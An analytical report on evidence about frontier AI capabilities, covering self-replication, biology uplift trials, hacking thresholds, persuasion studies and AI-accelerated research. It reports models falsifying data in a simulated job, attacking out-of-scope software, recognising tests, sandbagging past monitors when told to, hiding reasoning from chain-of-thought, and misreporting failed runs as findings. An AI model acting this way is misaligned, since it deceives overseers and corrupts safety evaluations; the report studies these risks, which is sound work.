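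A model that averages 60% on the components of self-replication may complete the whole process much less often. If replication needs four components and the model succeeds at each one 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. With a 5% success rate on each, it would do so about six times in a million, so on this assumption two years of progress raised the chance of completing the whole sequence by a factor of about 20,000. But a model could also average 60% by always passing some components and always failing another, in which case it would never replicate.

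The figures are also a year old, which is a long time at the pace described above. When the institute published them, it had seen these early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown such behaviour spontaneously (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). The component tests give no direct evidence on the earlier example of a model that pays its bills and survives for a month. Surviving that long would require keeping a plan going while providers and security teams try to shut the model down.

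### Biology and chemistry

The UK institute reported in December 2025 that models now do better than researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry. These tests mostly measure a model's knowledge, and both sides of the dispute expect LLMs to have a lot of it, so a high score does little to show which side is right. Trials with people are needed to find out whether this knowledge helps a beginner do laboratory work.

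Results from newer models conflict. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the biological tests for the High threshold and slightly better overall on those for the Critical threshold. But thezvi, a blogger who reads the companies' safety documents closely, notes that Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements in the same model. SecureBio, another outside group, found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats.

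The scores have several possible explanations. The tests cover different tasks, and small differences in score may be noise. A model can also lose points by refusing questions, and OpenAI had adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests. Thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised it was being tested and held back, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

### Automated AI research

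OpenAI uses five tests for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model has to diagnose failed experiments from OpenAI's own research, write faster code for the company's chips, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold, while GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller model released with it, did not. The two models were very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a threshold can separate systems that are similar overall.

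The answers to all five tasks can be checked by a program or against a known result, so success on them doesn't resolve LeCun's doubt about whether an LLM could choose which experiments to run.

Anthropic has nearly run out of tests for dangerous capabilities because, by August 2026, its models were scoring at or near the maximum on its best task-based measures. It continued to rate the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support the low rating. METR had seen passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

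### What still tests as absent

Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a perfect average on individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. On tasks that require avoiding detection, the model scored 52%, up from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stealth therefore seems to have improved far less than the ability to break in, which matters because most real targets have some monitoring.

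Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI rating the same model Critical, since both of OpenAI's conditions mention hardened targets. OpenAI's evidence included an attack in which Astra combined several flaws it had found in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The most likely explanation is that the two companies define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy doesn't settle the question, because the institute calls it hardened even though it lacked a security team and recent updates.

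OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can hide one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. If it cannot, it could deceive its monitors only on tasks easy enough to complete without written reasoning. But the UK institute's tests suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could.

Some other abilities have not been properly tested. For example, Zero Energy could not show whether a model can evade a capable security team, because there was no such team.

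### Thresholds crossed and not crossed

| Hazard | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (OpenAI) | Critical | Crossed by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by both GPT-6.2 models |
| Biological and chemical weapons (OpenAI) | High | Met by both GPT-6.2 models |
| Biological and chemical weapons (OpenAI) | Critical | Not declared crossed; OpenAI is preparing for it |
| AI self-improvement (OpenAI) | High | Crossed by GPT-6.2 Astra, not by GPT-6.2 Sol |
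| Known chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, CB-1) | Lower of two | Safeguards in force, because Anthropic could not rule the level out |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, CB-2) | Higher of two | Judged not crossed by Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

Companies sometimes act as though a model has crossed a threshold because they can't show that it hasn't. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By early September, it had enough evidence to say that the model met the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, saying that it had not established whether the model had reached the company's lower level but could no longer rule it out. Being unable to rule out a capability is a sensible reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence of that capability than a successful test.

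Anthropic's higher threshold covers help with weapons that could do more damage than any past catastrophe. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether such help meets the threshold is therefore a matter of judgement, and outsiders can see little of the evidence.

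Developers do not repeat the whole assessment for every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a range of tests but bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model was no more capable than the company's strongest one. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the assessment of the weaker one.

Safeguards that a threshold requires can also fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on a system its contractors used, affecting 133 million conversations. Before April 2026, a would-be attacker could probably have gained access by getting hired at one of the vendors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model Anthropic used to search the conversations flagged 1,197.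 Most came from Anthropic's own teams or people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Thresholds bind only the companies that adopt them. The UK institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, matched the leading companies' models on hacking tasks four to seven months later. On that basis, the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

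### What a failed test is worth

Suppose that a model attempts a task 10 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Failures in a row | Highest compatible success rate |
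|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Zero successes in 10 attempts therefore can't rule out a true success rate of 25%. By the same formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research job and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to detect the behaviour in that model.

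More attempts can't compensate for weak elicitation. The UK institute's short hacking tasks had a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, but the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million. Under the old limit, the institute would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure, even though the model succeeds every time it is allowed to finish.

The institute treats even the Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do. It thinks the models would do better with better software around them, a larger budget or a person steering them. Its scores for open-weight models may also be slightly low because it did not tune its tests to them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

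When a model fails a test, the testers must determine whether it lacked the ability, the tools or the time, or did not fully attempt the task. The case for an architectural limit rests mostly on such failures, so it depends more than the opposing case on how well testers elicit a model's abilities.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Testers usually measure it by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from replaying 54,218 of OpenAI employees' past coding tasks with new models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. In Apollo's own tests, the rate was 41% at Astra's second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. GPT-6.2 Astra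 showed even more signs of awareness.

These figures are probably too low, because a model can notice something without writing it down. They also depend on how artificial the test is. Another model, asked to pick the real record of a coding session from a pair, chose OpenAI's simulation 43% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so OpenAI's simulations were fairly convincing. Apollo's deliberately tempting scenarios were presumably less convincing.

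Results from tests of propensity are distorted most when a model knows it is being tested, because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra recognised the tests and how little time Apollo had.

Bad behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. The UK institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects that were not part of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions were more explicit about the internet. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the outside world might be simulated, which it was. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes this, but the institute points out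 that other companies' models have wrongly declared parts of their surroundings to be simulated before taking harmful actions in real incidents.

For tests of capability, awareness matters only if it leads a model to do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, and Astra succeeded, even against monitors built to detect sandbagging. Nobody has shown that Astra sandbags without being told to, and most of the evidence about its behaviour suggests that it doesn't. On OpenAI's tests, it broke rules and misled users less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

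Still, the result removes one reason to trust a low score. Developers could previously argue that a model that deliberately underperforms would reveal its intention in its chain of thought. OpenAI now reports that Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

### Anthropic's case against hidden abilities

Anthropic addressed this problem in its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to mid-July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but argued that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that its tests have missed. It had seen models misbehave, mostly by going too far in trying to finish a task, and had found no evidence of models misbehaving in secret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the disclosures alarming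 but was moderately reassured overall, partly because Anthropic did not have to publish them.

A lack of evidence for secret misbehaviour is only weak evidence against it, since successful secrecy would leave none. Training gives a better reason to doubt that models hide abilities, because a model that held back during RL would tend to lose the habit or the skill. Thousands of employees and millions of customers then use the model for real work, where a large hidden ability would have many chances to appear. Testers can also fine-tune a model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep underperforming.

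This reasoning works best for skills that people use every day, such as programming and finding security flaws. Engineers could hardly miss exceptional hacking ability in a model they work with. An ability to help with dangerous pathogens could more easily go unnoticed, because few customers ask for such help and filters block many who do. Outside groups have also reached different conclusions about the same model's abilities in this field.

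## Trials with human participants

A person who wants to do harm with what a model knows about biology has to ask it the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That result left open whether a beginner could do laboratory work with o3 that they couldn't do without it.

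An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results. A RAND-led paper defines such studies as measuring AI's effects on human performance "relative to a status quo" (abstract reproduced in Signature Science, 2026). The status quo is usually internet access, because much of the biological information a chatbot can provide is also online.

Users don't get the full benefit of a model's ability, even when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but less accurate than the models alone. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with LLMs 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models alone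 may have outscored the novices with LLMs partly because they were newer.

### Trials on paper

In most uplift trials, researchers have asked people to write plans or answer questions, because that is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early ones in 2024, and Anthropic has since reported several on its own models.

| Trial | Participants | What assessors scored | With AI, compared with the internet alone |
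|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | Plans for a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Answers about creating a biological threat | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Novices | Attack plans | Slightly better, but the best plan still had critical mistakes |
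| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Protocols for reconstructing a virus | 1.97 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Protocols for a catastrophic scenario | 0.64 against 0.37 of the available marks |

The table can't establish a trend, even though the gains seem to grow over time, because the tasks, participants and marking changed between trials. RAND's participants used public models that often refused to help, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version with weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, the improvement was statistically significant, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic also has a stake in how its models score, and outsiders can't see the plans.

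### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work with real equipment. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had already done this with only ten people. Hong and colleagues recruited 153, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

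The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The LLM group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Before the assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using LLMs.

The tasks imitated the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that is not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

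Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast of 77 superforecasters and experts had been 27% with LLMs and 12% without.

LLMs looked more useful on single tasks. In the LLM group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, though these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

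Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model that combined the trial's five tasks (the three core tasks, a pipetting exercise and an RNA measurement) and allowed for differences between people. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs might instead reduce that chance by about a quarter. The estimated probability that they help at all is 85.5%. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, accordingly describes a positive trend but no significant advantage on the full set of core tasks.

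### What nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would finish. Just nine participants did, so the trial could detect only a large effect. With five completions in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, by the team's own calculation. If LLMs had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. A non-significant result was therefore about 64% likely if LLMs doubled the odds, and roughly 95% likely if they made no difference. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand would now favour no difference by only about 3 to 2. The LLM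 group actually finished slightly less often, which favours no difference a little more.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If LLMs had raised the completion rate to the 27% that forecasters expected, the difference would almost certainly have been statistically significant. So mid-2025 models could do less for a beginner in eight weeks than their exam scores suggested.

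About one beginner in fifteen finished the core tasks without AI. That is a little disturbing, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and supplied materials, and their tasks didn't have to fit together into a single project. The result doesn't show that they could have set up a laboratory or built a dangerous virus.

### Wrong advice or untrained hands

A popular explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better text won't remove it, whatever architecture produces the text.

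However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

The participants' notebooks suggest a different problem, which is that many people chose the wrong DNA fragments. Choosing the right ones from a set of 17 was a purely computational task that came before assembly. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials as choosing correctly. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination, and another four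 used the wrong assembly method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate at the bench may therefore have been 41% (12 out of 29), not the 21% (12 out of 56) that the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable in other ways too. But it means bad advice was a large part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times.

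Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. The 2026 models are still LLMs, so those mistakes did not come from a permanent limit of the architecture. It is unclear whether better advice would help more beginners finish, because more than half of those with a workable plan failed anyway.

The users may be partly to blame. Two fifths of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph of a failed experiment often shows more than a beginner's description. A novice may also miss an error that a biologist would catch at once. In a project by OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 improved a DNA-assembly protocol over several rounds of real experiments. The LLM group also had GPT-5, though only for about the last two weeks of the trial, so a model from that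 period could be useful to skilled users. However, OpenAI's project was a demonstration on one simple system, with no comparison group of people.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. After learning that the LLM group's 2025 result was 5.2%, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median estimate of only 7% for a 2026 repeat. They made that estimate before the notebooks were analysed, and the analysis gives a reason to expect a higher figure.

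### Trials that would separate the explanations

Repeating the trial and changing only the models would leave most of this unresolved. If the completion rate stayed at 5%, either bad advice or the participants' lack of skill could explain it. A better trial would add a group that follows a protocol written by experts. If that group also failed, hands-on skill would be the barrier, and better text instructions would not help much. If it succeeded while the LLM group failed, the problem would lie in the models' advice or in the way people ask for it.

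To separate those two, researchers could give some of the LLM group a harness that prompts the model well, checks its answers and asks for photographs. They could also have experienced technicians follow the models' instructions exactly, without correcting them, so that the result didn't depend on the novices' questions or manual skill.

Researchers can test whether a model is out of date by randomly assigning people to use either that model or a newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this design by giving participants eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task and time limit, this difference is more likely to be due to the model than a difference between separate trials would be.

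To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this kind would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Measuring progress through the steps, as they also did, would reduce that number. Their trial cost $1.9 million, but METR says that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. Time is the harder constraint, because companies have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months.

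METR also wants trials with experts, which are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. These trials may matter more, because someone who can already do most of the work needs less help to become dangerous. A model that doesn't help a student could still be hazardous when used by a trained biologist.

If LLMs' architecture limited this kind of help, people with an expert's protocol would succeed, while people with each successive LLM would keep failing at the same steps, even with good prompting. One trial with models from a single summer can't show that pattern, and the corrected mistakes in choosing DNA fragments are slight evidence against it.

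### When the text is enough

A model can persuade people without a laboratory or a human helper. Researchers worry that this ability could assist fraud and propaganda, or let a badly behaved AI system evade oversight by persuading the people who oversee it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, totaling 18,978 conversations, that compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of increasingly skilled people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

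| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (against AI in the same experiment) |
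| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the first two experiments, no individual human estimate was higher than the AI average.

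The AI's advantage seems to come from speed rather than better arguments. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A propagandist has no reason to slow the AI down, and none of the proposed limits on transformers concerns how fast they can write.

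In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years.

When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared by about four and a half months. The experiments did not test speech or face-to-face meetings. Participants were also paid to hold a conversation, typically for 10 to 14 minutes, and few voters would do that with a stranger's chatbot unpaid. How much such a system could sway an election would therefore depend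 heavily on how often people talked to it.

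## AI in real research and office work

Automated AI research is on most lists of hazardous capabilities, so if LLMs can already do it, the claim that they can't become dangerous is wrong in at least one case. LeCun, Byrnes and Ruthenis all think the most dangerous AI will come from something other than today's LLMs. Even if they are right, the limits of LLMs could give little protection if LLMs help people develop that other kind of AI sooner. LLMs might help without being able to do the research alone, because a model that only writes code and runs experiments still saves its users time.

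### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much LLMs help is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, who interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts and internal surveys. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

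METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

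Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam's simpler explanation for much of the public record, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is that Anthropic was behind and has been catching up. A company can catch up quickly by adopting methods that others have already found, so 1.4 is probably a better guide to the whole field than 1.9.

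The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-times acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise steady.

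### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right and the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

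Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without its training compute growing any faster. But any acceleration explained by those inputs reduces the share that AI could explain.

Outsiders can't check METR's attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold the details,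 but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

Employees report much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

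Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

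Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers must be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If the growth rate of compute, $g_c$, stays the same, the growth rate of efficiency, $g_e$, has to rise by a factor of

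$$r = 2+\frac{g_c}{g_e}$$

for total growth to double. If the two rates were equal to begin with, $r$ is 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If $a$ is the weight of the researchers' work, and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers have to work $r^{1/a}$ times as fast for methods to improve $r$ times as fast. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, so $a$ is one half, and researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast for an $r$ of 2 to 3. She raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

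This is close to the 12 that employees reported, but the match is weak support for either number. If researchers' work had a weight of two thirds, the range before the final adjustment would be about 3 to 5, and at one third it would be 8 to 27. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it only shows how large the effect on researchers would have to be if METR is right.

### Anthropic's own threshold

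Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That week, Anthropic wrote more cautiously in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

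In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered more than two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

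Cotra's reading is reasonable, but one detail makes the definition harder to meet and another makes it easier. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier one, while METR compares it with a period that METR says may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some other time before AI helped much, then 1.9 times the slow period's pace isn't enough. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, and Cotra's summary doesn't require AI to do the research by itself.

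METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against an imminent ceiling, since METR had better information than almost anyone outside Anthropic. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its latest view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

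### Results on messier work

OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. From these figures, Naam estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. The OpenAI estimate already includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous tasks and for tool failures. It gives the 33-fold gap between benchmark trends and real research mentioned earlier, and the gap for Google is 41-fold. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Google has published data for only one period, so outsiders can't calculate its trend.

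Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

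In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up. Mistakes of this kind are dangerous for automated research because the code runs and the numbers look real, but the conclusion is wrong.

Newer models didn't change the overall verdict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. However, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining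 tasks. The verdict is sound evidence about those tasks, but it can't show how much of Epoch's work AI has already taken over.

Freelance work shows the trend more clearly. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real paid projects from fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% less than eight months later. The evaluators had tested Fable 5 on only 218 of the projects, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

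The low score shows that AI is far from replacing freelancers. The sixfold rise is evidence against the view that LLMs can't improve at this kind of work, where many projects have no answer that a program could check. There could still be a limit above 16%.

### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. The newest benchmark figure, for GPT-6 Astra, is a working week at 50% reliability, which is 150 times Naam's 16 minutes for OpenAI. On the curve fitted earlier to Claude Mythos Preview, a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon. If OpenAI's internal tasks follow a similar curve, the difference between 50% and 80% reliability explains a factor of four and leaves a factor of about 38 unexplained.

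The benchmark's task times also come from skilled people who are new to the project, while a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If the lengths of OpenAI's tasks are times for its own researchers, and specialists are ten times as fast, the gap falls to a factor of about four. At one doubling every four months, that would mean a delay of eight months. If specialists are only three times as fast, the gap is a factor of about 13, and the delay would be 15 months.

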